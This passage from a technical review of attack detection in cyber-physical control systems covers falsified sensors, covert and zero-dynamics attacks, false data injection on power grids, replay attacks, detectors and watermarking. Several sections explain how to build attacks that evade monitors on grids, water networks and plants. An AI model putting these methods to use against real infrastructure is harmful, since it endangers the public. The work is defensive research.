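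Each sensor gets a variable that is 1 if the sensor is false and 0 if it is clean. The logic solver chooses values for these variables, with at most s of them equal to 1. The numerical solver then uses least squares to find the state that best fits the supposedly clean sensors. If the fit is perfect, the search ends. Otherwise, at least one of those sensors must be false, and the program adds this as a constraint before the logic solver chooses again.

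A failed fit alone rules out little, so the program looks for a small group of sensors that already contradict one another. It takes the p − 2s sensors with the smallest errors in the failed fit and adds the one with the largest error. If this group is consistent, the program replaces the added sensor with the one that has the next largest error, continuing until a contradiction appears. A contradictory group of at most p − 2s + 1 sensors always exists.

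Suppose that a tank has five gauges, at most two of them false, and the readings are 5, 5, 5, 9 and 7. The search could go like this:

1. Assume that all the gauges are clean. The best fit is the average, 6.2. The gauge reading 7 has the smallest error and the gauge reading 9 the largest, and they contradict each other. At least one of them is false.
2. Assume that only the 9 is false. The average of the rest is 5.5, and the 7 contradicts the first gauge, which reads 5. At least one of those two is false.
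3. Assume that only the 7 is false, which satisfies both constraints so far. The average of the rest is 6, and the 9 contradicts the first gauge.
4. Assume that the 9 and the 7 are both false. The other three agree, so the level is 5.

The search took four checks, although there are 16 sets of at most two gauges.

The search can be shorter still if the plant is 3s-sparse observable. If the p − 2s sensors with the smallest errors are all consistent with one state, the program marks them all as clean. At most s of them can be false, so at least p − 3s are clean, which is enough to determine the state. The false sensors must therefore be among the other 2s. For 20 sensors and s = 5, this leaves at most 638 sets to check instead of 21,700.

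The small contradictory groups have a weaker theoretical guarantee. Shoukry and colleagues prove that, with them, the search needs at most as many checks as there are ways to choose p − 2s + 1 sensors from p. With 20 sensors and s = 9, the limit is 1,140 checks, compared with 431,910 for a plain search. With s = 5, it is 167,960, more than a plain search would ever need, so the evidence for a benefit there is experimental. In simulations with up to 60 sensors, the groups reduced the number of checks by a factor of 50 on average, and by a factor of 75 when combined with the test for agreement.

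Shoukry and colleagues also measured running times on a desktop computer with a 3.4 GHz processor, and report that their program was about ten times faster than alternative techniques. They varied the number of state variables from 10 to 150 with 20 sensors, and the number of sensors from 3 to 150 with 50 state variables. Their program was always faster than the convex decoder, which also gave wrong answers in several cases. Adding sensors slowed their program, but adding state variables barely did. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, handled additional sensors better but additional state variables worse.

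Half the sensors were under attack in these comparisons. No decoder can guarantee the right answer in that case, so the accuracy results depend on the particular attacks that Shoukry and colleagues used.

They also applied the program to a model of a small ground vehicle with a GPS receiver and two wheel encoders that measure speed. The attacker switched between the encoders and fed in random noise, a jump followed by a steady drift, and a replay of old readings. The program estimated the state and identified the attacked encoder in each case. But the attacker left alone the GPS receiver, the only sensor that measured position. A constant offset in its readings would have gone unnoticed, as with the rotor-angle sensor on the grid.

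Some onboard computers are too small for either method. For these, Shoukry and Tabuada developed gradient-descent algorithms that improve an estimate of the state and the attack vector in small steps that each take little computation. One updates its estimate as each new reading arrives instead of starting again with a full batch. In their simulations, the algorithms ran about ten times faster than standard solvers for the convex problem. However, Shoukry and colleagues note that these algorithms are guaranteed to be correct only for plants that meet restrictive conditions.

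### What noise changes

With noisy sensors, even the true state does not fit the clean readings perfectly. The decoder therefore has to accept a sensor as clean if its errors are small enough to be noise, so an attacker can avoid detection by keeping a sensor's errors that small.

Suppose the tank has three gauges, each accurate to within 1 cm, and one may be false. Two clean gauges can differ by up to 2 cm, so a decoder might accept any two gauges that differ by no more than that and average them. If a clean gauge reads 1 cm too high, the attacker can set the false one 2 cm higher still, and the average is then 2 cm too high. The attacker cannot cause a larger error, because a false gauge set further off would differ from both of the others by more than 2 cm. The median of the three gauges would be wrong by at most 1 cm.

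Shoukry and colleagues prove a general version for their search. Let N be a bound on the combined noise of all the sensors over the time window. Ignoring rounding in the solver, the squared error of the estimate is at most a fixed multiple of

ō N² / (1 − Δ)

whatever the attacker does to s sensors. The number ō measures how much a least-squares fit can amplify noise in the readings into error in the state. The number Δ is the largest share of an attack, measured by its squared size, that the fit can absorb by shifting the estimated state. The 2s-sparse observability condition ensures that Δ is less than 1. An attack on a sensor is certain to be found if its squared size exceeds a fixed multiple of N²/(1 − Δ). Smaller attacks may stay hidden, but the bound limits the damage they can do.

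A plant can therefore pass the observability test and still be poorly protected if Δ is close to 1. The car with feedback has this weakness to some degree. Its wheel-speed sensor reveals a false GPS offset because, after one step, a car that had really overshot would be moving back at 0.1 metres per second for every metre past its target.

Without noise, this exposes an offset of any size. But if the wheel-speed reading can be wrong by 0.1 metres per second, a car 1 metre past its target could still give a reading of zero after one step, so an offset of up to 1 metre can go unnoticed. With weaker feedback, the car would move back more slowly and a larger offset could stay hidden.

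The bound assumes that the noise never exceeds a known limit. Gaussian noise has no such limit, so any guarantee for it can only concern the average error or hold with a certain probability.

### Controlling a plant without knowing its state

An operator usually wants the state in order to control the plant. Fawzi and colleagues show that if the controller has to work fast enough, it can't succeed under attack unless some decoder can recover the state.

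Their theorem concerns a controller that uses only the readings, some of which may be false. Suppose that for every starting state and every attack on s sensors, it brings the state towards zero at least as fast as

‖x(t)‖ ≤ κ αᵗ ‖x(0)‖

for some constant κ and some α that is less than 1 and less than the magnitude of every eigenvalue of A. Then a decoder can recover the state despite any attack on s sensors.

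Suppose that no decoder can recover the state. Then two different starting states can produce the same readings forever, each with at most s false sensors. The controller therefore applies the same inputs in both cases. These inputs cancel when we subtract one case from the other, so the gap between the two states evolves according to A alone and cannot shrink faster than the eigenvalues of A allow. But if the controller worked as promised, both states would approach zero faster than that, and so would the gap, which is a contradiction.

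For example, when the two position receivers on the car with a wheel-speed sensor differ by 500 metres, the car may be in either place. Any push shifts both possible positions equally, so they stay 500 metres apart and cannot both reach the target. By the theorem, no controller can meet such a bound, however slow, because both eigenvalues of the car's matrix are 1.

An engineer can therefore design the decoder that recovers the state separately from the ordinary controller that acts on it, without losing any tolerance to sensor attacks. The theorem covers only attacks on sensors, because in general no controller can stabilise a plant whose actuators are also under attack.

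A controller that relies on readings an attacker can falsify cannot raise the tolerance either, because the estimator already has the controller's inputs to the system, so they add no information. The feedback in the earlier car example helped only because that controller read the true state, so its pushes carried information that the attacker could not alter.

The theorem needs its condition on speed. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a plant in which every state variable halves at each step and has its own sensor. Five cups of tea, each with one thermometer, behave roughly this way if the state is how much warmer each cup is than the room. No decoder can correct even one false thermometer, because nothing else measures that cup. But every cup still cools to room temperature if the controller does nothing. The theorem applies only if the tea has to cool faster than it would by itself,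 and no controller can guarantee that for all five cups if one thermometer may be false.

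## Which attacks can no monitor detect?

The bounds on false sensors mostly assume that the attacker does not tamper with the plant itself. An attacker who also controls a heater, valve or engine can do damage and then falsify readings to hide it. A *monitor* is a program that decides from the readings and the commanded inputs whether an attack is under way. Some attacks produce readings that no monitor could distinguish from normal ones.

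### Readings with two explanations

Take a room whose thermometer shows how far the temperature is above normal. Without heating, half of any excess disappears each hour, so

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + a(t)

where u(t) is the heat that the controller orders and a(t) is heat that an attacker adds through the same heater. Suppose the controller orders nothing and the thermometer shows 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. An untouched room would return to normal, so something is wrong. Either the attacker is adding one degree of heat every hour, or the room is still at 0 and the attacker is falsifying the thermometer. The readings fit both.

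*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) defines two degrees of ambiguity. Here y(x, a) denotes the readings the plant gives from starting state x under attack a, which now includes false inputs as well as false readings.

- An attack is *undetectable* if y(x, a) = y(x′, 0) at every step for some starting state x′. This is the earlier definition, extended to attacks on the plant itself.
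- An attack is *unidentifiable* if y(x, a) = y(x′, a′) at every step for some x′ and some attack a′ on a different set of components that is no larger. Components are sensors and state variables.

The attack on the room is detectable, but it is unidentifiable because extra heat and a false thermometer each involve one component. Every undetectable attack is also unidentifiable, because "no attack" is an alternative that involves no components.

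Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an unidentifiable attack on k components exists if and only if an undetectable attack on at most 2k components exists. The proof follows the earlier one for sensors, where correcting s false sensors requires being able to detect 2s. If two attacks give the same readings, their difference is an attack on at most 2k components that leaves every reading at zero. Conversely, splitting an undetectable attack in half gives two attacks with the same readings.

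In the room, the combined attack, known as a covert attack, adds one degree of heat every hour and subtracts 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on from the thermometer's reading. The room warms up, but the thermometer shows 0 throughout.

### Monitors that check one moment at a time

A *static* monitor checks only whether the readings at one moment fit some state. A *dynamic* monitor also uses the matrix A to check whether successive readings could follow from one another. If an attacker applies the car's brakes, a static monitor detects nothing, because the GPS, beacon receiver and wheel-speed sensor all correctly report a slower car. A dynamic monitor can detect that the car has slowed without a command. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that a static monitor misses every attack that acts only on the plant's dynamics.

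Power grids have long relied on static checks. The control centre estimates the voltage angles in the grid from power meters, and raises an alarm if the residual ‖y − Cx̂‖, where x̂ is the estimate, exceeds a threshold. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to get past this check. The attacker picks any change z in the state and adds e = Cz to the meters. The estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + z, and the new residual is

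(y + Cz) − C(x̂ + z) = y − Cx̂

which is exactly the old one. If the original readings passed the test, so do the false ones, whatever the threshold.

Suppose one power line brings 3 megawatts into a substation and two others carry away 1 and 2. If an attacker adds 1 to the readings of the incoming meter and the first outgoing meter, the three meters show 4, 2 and 2, which still balance.

The attacker must know C, which depends on the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines, and must control every meter where Cz is not zero. The attacker doesn't need access to the generators or knowledge of the current state. Power companies usually keep the grid's configuration secret, but Liu and colleagues point to a commercial map of North American power plants, major substations and high-voltage lines as one place an attacker could start.

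An attacker who controls any p − n + 1 meters can always mount such an attack. The other n − 1 meters must show no change, which gives n − 1 equations for the n entries of z, and these always have a non-zero solution. In real grids the attacker needs far fewer meters, because each meter responds to only a few of the angles. In the test grids that Liu and colleagues used, which had 9 to 300 connection points, four well-chosen meters were enough to introduce some error. With randomly chosen meters, the attacker needed 30 to 70 per cent of them for a reasonable chance of success. In the largest grid, which has 1,122 meters, ten were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen angle.

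Pasqualetti and colleagues apply a dynamic monitor to the 14-point grid, with the same 35 meters as in the power grid model of Fawzi and colleagues. If the rotor-angle meter is known to be correct, the monitor detects any falsification of the other 34, even if the attacker controls all of them. The history of that one angle determines the whole state, so the monitor can compute what every other meter should show. The static check cannot do this, because a single reading of one angle gives almost no information about the other state variables.

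The result assumes noise-free readings and an exact model. Deducing the state of a whole grid from one meter would probably work much less well with noisy readings. According to *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, grid operators had stayed with static checks because slow communication links could not carry continuous measurements and an accurate dynamic model was hard to obtain. The paper argues that newer instruments had largely removed both obstacles.

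### Movements that no sensor shows

Dynamic monitors also cannot detect some attacks. A plant's *zero dynamics* are the ways its state can move, under a suitable attack, while every reading stays at zero. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an attack is undetectable by a dynamic monitor if and only if it excites only the zero dynamics. The proof uses the same subtraction as before. If an attacked run gives the same readings as a normal run, their difference is a movement with zero readings. Conversely, an attacker can add any such movement to a normal run without changing the readings.

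To look for one, Chen, Kar and Moura (2015), in *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information*, use a pair of equations that, in the notation used here, read

Az + Bg = λz

Cz + h = 0

Here z is a non-zero state, λ is a number, g is a set of false inputs and h is a set of false readings. The entries of g and h are zero for every actuator and sensor that the attacker does not control. If the attacker adds λᵗg to the inputs and λᵗh to the readings, the hidden part of the state at time t is λᵗz. This part decays to zero if |λ| < 1 and grows if |λ| > 1. If the attacker controls no actuators, g is zero and z is an eigenvector of A, so the condition reduces to the earlier eigenvector test.

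Suppose the room with the thermometer is next to a second room without one. A heat pump can move heat from the first room to the second. For every degree it cools the first room, it warms the second by 1.5 degrees, because the electricity that drives it also turns into heat. Each hour the second room loses 10 per cent of its excess temperature to the first room and 2 per cent to the outside.

If the second room is one degree too warm, the leak should warm the first room by 0.1 degrees, and the thermometer would show it. But the attacker can make the pump remove exactly that 0.1. The second room then loses 0.12 degrees and gains 0.15, so its excess grows to 1.03 degrees. An hour later the attacker removes 0.103 degrees, and so on. The thermometer stays at 0 while the second room's excess grows by 3 per cent an hour.

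The attack also works if both rooms start at their normal temperature. The thermometer then shows what it would show if the second room had started one degree too cold and were recovering normally, so there are no grounds for an alarm. If the attacker uses an initial discrepancy of 0.1 degrees instead of one degree, the thermometer never differs from its normal reading by more than about 0.015 degrees, yet after 150 hours the second room is more than 8 degrees too warm.

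This attacker needs an accurate model and control of the pump, but does not need to tamper with a sensor. The danger depends on the plant. If the pump delivered only as much heat as it took, the hidden excess would shrink by 2 per cent an hour, and the attack would achieve little. A thermometer in the second room would rule the attack out.

The same holds for a car's steering. According to *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026), a monitor that measures only sideways acceleration leaves a hidden movement, called the zero dynamics, that grows in some cars and dies out in others, depending on the balance between the front and rear axles. If the monitor also measures the yaw rate (how fast the car turns about its vertical axis), no zero dynamics remain.

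*Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) points out that an attacker often cannot get an accurate enough model. It also discusses "robust" zero-dynamics attacks, which can still drive the hidden movement without limit while having a small but nonzero effect on the readings.

#### Pushes that cancel each other

With two actuators, an attacker can use one to hide the effect of the other. Pasqualetti and colleagues simulate a small grid with three generators, in which the monitor measures only the rotor angle and frequency of the first. The attacker varies the power drawn at two points elsewhere in the grid. Both disturbances reach the first generator only through the voltage angle where it connects to the grid, so the attacker can choose the second to cancel the first there. The other two generators become unstable while the first stays at its normal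 operating point.

This depends on the layout of the grid rather than on exact numbers. If the starting state is known and a layout has fewer separate paths from the attacked points to the sensors than it has attacked points, almost every network with that layout is open to such an attack. In the example, replacing the frequency sensor with one that measures the voltage angle at another point creates a second path. Attacks that can be mistaken for a different starting state are still possible, but the values Pasqualetti and colleagues compute for this grid imply that the hidden effects of these attacks die out.

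#### Knowing how the plant started

Chen and colleagues study how a monitor can use facts about the starting state that no attacker can alter. For example, the operator of a remote-controlled vehicle may know that it started at rest. If the monitor had reliable information that both rooms in the house started at their normal temperature, the attacker could no longer make the pump's effect look like the effect of a cold second room.

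Even with complete knowledge of the starting state, a monitor cannot detect an attack that leaves the readings the same as they would have been without it. The two disturbances in the grid together form such an attack, and the covert attack on the room is another.

Some attacks stay hidden only for a while. For example, if the monitor measures only the car's position, an extra push shows up one step late. Chen and colleagues give the condition under which an attacker can extend an attack indefinitely without being detected.

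### Replaying old readings

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies attackers by what they know about the system, which signals they can read and which they can alter. A replay attack, like the one at Natanz, requires no knowledge of the system. The attacker only needs to be able to record and overwrite the sensor signals and act on the plant.

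A recording does not respond to later events. In the room, a replay of zeros looks right as long as the controller orders no heat. If the controller orders one degree an hour, the thermometer should climb towards 2, but the recording still shows 0. Defenders can use this to detect replays by adding small secret changes to the inputs. A replay is therefore undetectable only while the plant would have behaved as it did during the recording.

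### The covert attack

*A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Smith, 2011) describes an attack whose false readings still respond to the operator's commands. The attacker uses a model of the plant to compute only the effect of the attacker's own input, then subtracts that effect from the real readings.

In the room, let a = 1 at every step and let the controller order no heat. The attacker computes m(t+1) = 0.5m(t) + 1, starting from m(0) = 0, and reports x(t) − m(t) instead of x(t).

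| Hour | True temperature x | Attacker's correction m | Reported temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Long run | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If the controller now orders one degree of heat an hour, the true temperature climbs to 4 and the reported temperature to 2, as the controller expects. If someone opens a window, the reported temperature also falls by the expected amount. A secret test signal does not expose the attack, because its effect passes through to the readings unchanged. The attacker does not need to know the room's temperature when the attack begins, since m covers only the effect of the extra heat.

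An attacker who knows the model and controls both the inputs and the sensors can therefore make the sensors report exactly the values, including noise, that the plant would have produced without the attack. No statistical test on those readings can detect the attack. Anand and colleagues also call such attacks provably undetectable, but they note that much of the literature assumes an attacker can alter either the sensors or the actuators, not both.

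Smith demonstrates the attack in a simulation of two irrigation canals, where a controller sets the water levels by moving two gates. The attacker lowers the first canal by 10 centimetres. When the controller raises its target from 64 to 94 centimetres, the reported level follows to 94 but the true level reaches only 84. The only visible sign is that the second canal's reported level deviates by 3 centimetres for about ten minutes after the attack begins. Smith argues that noise and small disturbances would hide it.

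### What the attacker needs to know

Teixeira and colleagues say that a covert attack requires full knowledge of the plant, the controller and the monitor. Smith's construction needs only the model of the plant, because the attacker cancels only an effect that arises in the plant. Knowing the monitor helps an attacker whose model is slightly wrong, because the remaining error has to stay below the alarm threshold.

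Suppose the attacker believes the room keeps 0.4 of its excess temperature each hour instead of 0.5. The correction becomes m(t+1) = 0.4m(t) + 1, which settles at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. The true temperature still settles at 2. The reported temperature is 0 for the first two readings, then 0.1, 0.19 and 0.25, and settles at about 0.33.

The monitor can detect the attack from that reading. A room with no heating should lose half of any excess each hour, so the next reading after 0.33 should be 0.17. Instead, the monitor receives 0.33 again, and the residual of 0.17 recurs every hour.

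With a noisy thermometer, the monitor has to allow small residuals. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) analyses the resulting trade-off between stealth and effect for an attacker whose model is off by a constant factor. The uncancelled part of the effect is proportional to the model error and to the size of the push, and it stays hidden if it is small enough to remain below the threshold that allows for noise. In the room, an attacker who adds 0.1 degrees an hour instead of 1 leaves a steady error of only 0.03 degrees, but the room also warms by only 0.2 degrees. A monitor that averages many readings still has some advantage, because averaging reduces random noise but not a steady error.

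An attack that stays below a monitor's threshold is *stealthy* against that monitor, but a better monitor might catch it. An *undetectable* attack gets past every monitor that receives the same signals. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that any attack that is undetectable without noise remains undetectable with it, so noise can only add to the attacker's options.

An attacker who can read the true thermometer can also improve the model. The room warms from 0 to 1 to 1.5, but a factor of 0.4 predicts 1.4 for the last value, so the attacker can correct the factor. *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (2026) describes earlier work in which attackers estimate the plant and the controller from the signals in the loop before they begin the covert attack. It examines whether a defender could detect this learning stage.

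An attacker may need to know only a small part of a large plant's model. Pasqualetti and colleagues describe how to steal water from a supply network with two reservoirs, three tanks, 119 pipes and seven pressure sensors. The thief takes water from one reservoir, falsifies the one sensor that measures its pressure, and adjusts a nearby pump so that the rest of the network receives the same flow as before. The thief needs to know how the reservoir's pressure affects the pump, but nothing else about the network. The other six sensors are accurate and show nothing unusual. If there were a flow meter between the reservoir and the pump, the thief would have to falsify that as well.

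Whether an attack can be detected also depends on where the monitor is. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) distinguishes a monitor at the control station, which receives the ordered inputs and the possibly false readings, from one at the plant, which receives the actual inputs and the true readings. In the covert attack on the room, the control station's record shows no heat ordered and a temperature of 0, while the plant's record shows one degree of heat an hour and a temperature of 2. Each record fits the model perfectly, so the attack appears only if someone compares the heat ordered with the heat delivered. To make that comparison, one monitor has to receive the other's record by a route the attacker does not control.

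## What do physical models and secret test signals add?

An attacker who has an exact model and controls both the inputs and the sensors can get past any monitor. Many attackers have less, such as a rough model, control of one sensor, or a recording of past sensor readings. A monitor with a good physical model can catch some of them and limit the damage others do.

### From residual to alarm

A detector compares each new reading with a model's prediction and raises an alarm if the differences, called residuals, become too large. The model can come from physical laws, such as the rule that a tank's level rises with the inflow minus the outflow, or from fitting equations to past data.

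Take the room that loses half its excess temperature each hour. Suppose that the thermometer is exact, but draughts also change the temperature by a random amount each hour, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The residual is

r(t+1) = y(t+1) − 0.5y(t) − u(t)

which, without an attack, is just the latest draught.

The *chi-squared test* squares the residual and divides it by its normal variance, here 0.01. (With several sensors it uses rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal residuals.) With an alarm threshold of 3.84, normal draughts set it off 5 per cent of the time, or once every 20 hours. Raising the threshold to 9, which corresponds to a residual of 0.3 degrees, cuts false alarms to about one every 370 hours, but the detector then misses every attack that keeps the residual at or below 0.3 degrees.

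The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S(t+1) = max(0, S(t) + |r(t+1)| − b)

The constant b is a little larger than the normal average of |r|, so S usually stays near zero. When S exceeds a threshold, the alarm goes off and S restarts at zero. In the room, the average of |r| is about 0.08. Let b = 0.15 and the threshold be 0.4. An attacker who produces a residual of 0.2 every hour never sets off the chi-squared test, because 0.2²/0.01 is only 4. But S grows by 0.05 an hour and passes 0.4 in the ninth hour. With these settings, CUSUM also gives far fewer false alarms than the chi-squared test. However, a single residual of 0.35 sets off the chi-squared test at once and adds only 0.2 to S.

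### What fits under the threshold

An attacker who controls the thermometer and knows the test can keep the residual exactly at the limit. Against the chi-squared test, the attacker can add 0.3 degrees every hour. Half of the accumulated error disappears each hour, so the reported temperature ends up about 0.6 degrees from the true one.

Against CUSUM, the attacker can use up the allowance in the first hour with a residual of 0.55, but after that the residual can be at most 0.15 each hour. The error then falls back to about 0.3 degrees.

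These errors stay small because past disturbances to the room fade. In a sealed tank they persist, so if an attacker can add 0.3 to each reading's residual, the error after 100 readings is 30. Some plants magnify errors. Suppose any deviation in a plant doubles at every step unless the controller corrects it, and the attacker controls the only sensor. The attacker adds 0.1 once, and from then on reports the true reading plus an amount that doubles each time. The later readings fit the model perfectly, so they produce no residuals. After ten doublings the error is about 100. The controller keeps the reported state near zero while the true state moves further and further away from it.

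*False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) studies this kind of attack on a plant with Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter and an alarm on abnormal readings. According to Khazraei and Pajic's summary, a stealthy attacker can drive the estimation error up without limit if and only if the plant is unstable and the compromised sensors respond to its unstable movements. The attacker must also be able to hide the error, because readings from any honest sensor that responds to the unstable movement will contradict the false ones as the error grows. So for at least one unstable eigenvector, the attacker must control every sensor that responds to it, which matches the earlier eigenvector test.

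A residual of exactly 0.3 every hour would look odd on a plot. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) therefore defines stealth without fixing the defender's test. As the defender collects more readings, a good test can make false alarms exponentially rarer while still catching the attack with reasonable probability. An attack is ε-stealthy if no such test can reduce false alarms at an exponential rate greater than ε. The smaller ε is, the more data any defender needs to detect the attack.

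### Measuring a detector by the damage it allows

Engineers usually compare detectors by plotting the share of attacks caught against the false alarm rate. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, point out that this does not work against an attacker who knows the detector and adapts. If the defender lowers the alarm threshold, the attacker makes a smaller change and stays below it, so the share of attacks caught is always zero.

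They propose plotting two other quantities for each threshold:

- the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause in a variable that matters for safety, such as the acidity of water;
- the expected time between false alarms.

Among detectors with the same time between false alarms, the best one allows the least damage. The time between false alarms is easier to interpret than a false alarm rate, because a rate of 0.1 per cent means little to an operator who doesn't know how often the detector makes a decision.

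In one paper's survey of earlier work, most detectors judged each residual by itself, as the chi-squared test does. CUSUM allowed less damage than these detectors in the paper's tests on a small treatment plant, on data from a working water utility and in simulations. In the simulations, single-residual tests did better only at thresholds so low that false alarms came every few seconds.

The detector's model also matters. Urbina and colleagues simulated the control that keeps a power grid at 60 hertz. The attacker could alter the control input, while the detector saw only the ordered input and the resulting frequency. A model that used the ordered inputs kept the frequency deviation about ten times smaller than one that predicted each frequency only from earlier ones.

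The controller can limit the damage too. With a *proportional* controller, which responds only to the present error, the attacker could hold the frequency well away from 60 hertz unnoticed. A controller with an *integral* term also responds to the sum of past errors, so its correction keeps growing while the deviation lasts. The detector's model predicts the effect of this correction, so the attacker has to reduce the attack to stay hidden, and the frequency returns to 60 hertz. The frequency can still deviate widely before then, and a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 hertz can damage generators. The integral term gave no such protection against false sensor readings.

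Urbina and colleagues leave open how a plant should respond automatically to an alarm. For example, it could ignore its sensors and run on the model's predictions for a while. They argue that the designer then has to check that a false alarm can't push the plant into an unsafe state.

### A secret signal in the input

Replayed readings come from the plant itself, so they can look entirely normal. Whether a chi-squared test notices a replay depends on the filter and the controller. Their estimate at the time of the recording and their estimate during the replay both receive the same readings, so the difference between the two evolves according to the matrix

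(A + BL)(I − KC)

where L is the controller's gain and K is the Kalman filter's. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) explains that the test is useless if this matrix is stable, because the difference dies out and the residuals become those of the recording. If the matrix is unstable, the difference grows and exposes the replay.

*Physical watermarking* solves this problem by making small, secret, random changes to the input. An old recording therefore lacks the response to the current changes.

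Suppose the room's controller adds a secret random amount of heat e(t) each hour, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The monitor includes this amount in its predictions, so without an attack the residual is still just the draught. During a replay, the residual is the recorded draught plus the old secret heat minus the new secret heat. Its variance is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01, three times the normal value.

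The secret heat also disturbs the room. This is the result for the chi-squared test with a threshold of 9, if the controller orders no other heat:

| Standard deviation of the secret heat | Typical deviation of the room's temperature | Average time until an alarm during a replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 degrees | 370 hours |
| 0.05 | 0.13 degrees | 70 hours |
| 0.1 | 0.16 degrees | 12 hours |
| 0.2 | 0.26 degrees | 3 hours |

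The first row is the false alarm rate, since without a secret signal the replay looks normal.

Engineers usually measure the loss of control performance by the *LQG cost*, the average of the squared state deviations and squared inputs, weighted as the operator chooses. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) finds the watermark that best balances this cost against detection. It measures detection by how far the distribution of readings during a replay differs from normal. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Goyal, Somarakis and colleagues, 2022) designs the controller and the watermark together and tests the result on a simplified chemical plant with three tanks.

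Most of this work assumes a linear plant. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends it to nonlinear plants with *incremental gains*, which bound how far apart two runs of a plant can drift when their inputs differ. The paper gives conditions that guarantee a chosen level of detection and keep the loss of performance within a chosen limit, but it covers only replay attacks.

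### A sensor that simulates the plant

An attacker who knows the model can do better than replay a recording. Suppose the attacker controls the thermometer's computer and knows the controller's rule. Without a watermark, the attacker can use the readings it has reported to calculate how much heat the controller orders. It can then simulate a room with invented draughts and report the simulated temperature without measuring anything. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) shows that the controller cannot detect this, because the invented draughts could have been real.

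If the heater adds a secret amount e(t), the simulation no longer matches. Satchidanandan and Kumar have the actuator run two tests on the reported readings. For the room, with both the draughts and the secret heat at a standard deviation of 0.1, they are:

1. The average of r² must be 0.01, where r is the residual after subtracting all the heat, including the secret heat.
2. The average of (r + e)² must be 0.02, where e is the secret heat added in the hour before the reading.

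A simulation without the secret heat gives r = w′ − e, where w′ is the invented draught. If the invented draughts are as large as real ones, the average of r² is 0.02 and the simulation fails the first test. Inventing no draughts lowers the average to the required 0.01, but then r + e is always zero, so the simulation fails the second test.

A cleverer sensor might measure the true temperature and alter the draughts it reports. Let v be the false amount it adds to the draught w, so that r = w + v. The first test then requires the average of v² + 2vw to be zero. If that holds, the second test requires v to be uncorrelated with e. The sensor sees only the combined effect e + w and can't separate the two, so if v is uncorrelated with e, it must also be uncorrelated with w. The average of 2vw is then zero, so the average of v² must be zero too.

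This holds even if every sensor is malicious and the sensors cooperate, provided that the actuators are honest and the network is secure. For a stable plant, the reported state then equals the true state except for an error whose average square is zero. In a plant with one state variable, where x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t+1) and the controller sets u = fx, the average squared deviation is

(σ_w² + b²σ_e²) / (1 − |a + bf|²)

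where σ_w and σ_e are the standard deviations of the noise and the secret signal. The operator therefore pays only for the second term in the numerator. This is the formula behind the temperatures in the table.

The guarantee covers only averages over an infinitely long run, which a single large false reading does not affect. Satchidanandan and Kumar therefore also describe tests that run for a limited time and control the rate of false alarms. In an unstable plant, even one false reading can be enough for an attack. In the plant whose deviations double, the attacker makes one false change of 0.1 and then adds the growing error to the live readings. These readings still contain the correct response to the secret signal, so they pass both tests.

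### Why a test signal cannot expose every attack

Pasqualetti and colleagues compare a monitor that injects a test signal, which they call an *active* monitor, with one that has the same model but only observes. They prove that the same attacks are undetectable to both.

The readings of a linear plant are the sum of its responses to the starting state, the attack and the test signal. Suppose that without a test signal, an attacked run gives the same readings as a normal run from another starting state. Adding the same test signal to both runs changes their readings equally, so the readings still match, even if the attacker does not know the signal.

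But watermarking exposes replays. The theorem covers attacks that add false amounts to the live signals, leaving the plant's response to the test signal in place. A replay overwrites the readings, which removes that response. An attacker could imitate a replay by adding false amounts, but only if those amounts depended on the secret signal. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that a replay is not a worst-case attack.

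| Attack | Reported reading | Does a secret signal expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | An old recording | Yes |
| Simulation, without access to the input | The model's output without the secret signal | Yes |
| Simulation, with live access to the input | The model's output with the secret signal | No |
| Covert attack | The true reading minus the effect of the attacker's own input | No |
| Growing error in an unstable plant | The true reading plus an amount that follows the plant's own behaviour | No |

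The third row follows from Satchidanandan and Kumar's tests. If the malicious thermometer can read the heat actually delivered, its simulation includes the secret amount, the residual is just the invented draught, and the thermometer passes both tests. The defender therefore has to keep secret both the input that reaches the plant and the random numbers used to produce it.

A watermark can expose attackers who lack the model or live access to the inputs. The covert attacker has both.

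### Changing the plant in secret

*Moving-target defence* is meant to keep the attacker from knowing the plant's model. The defender randomly varies the plant itself and knows its current settings, but the attacker does not.

Suppose a vent in the room changes each hour, so that the room keeps either 0.3 or 0.7 of its excess temperature. The covert attacker adds one degree of heat an hour and subtracts the expected effect from the sensor reading, using the average factor of 0.5. Once the attacker is subtracting 2 degrees, the gap between the actual and average factors leaves an error of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 degrees, plus or minus the draught. The chi-squared test with a threshold of 9 raises an alarm at an error of 0.3 degrees. The theorem on test signals doesn't rule out detection here, because it assumes that the attacker knows the plant's matrices.

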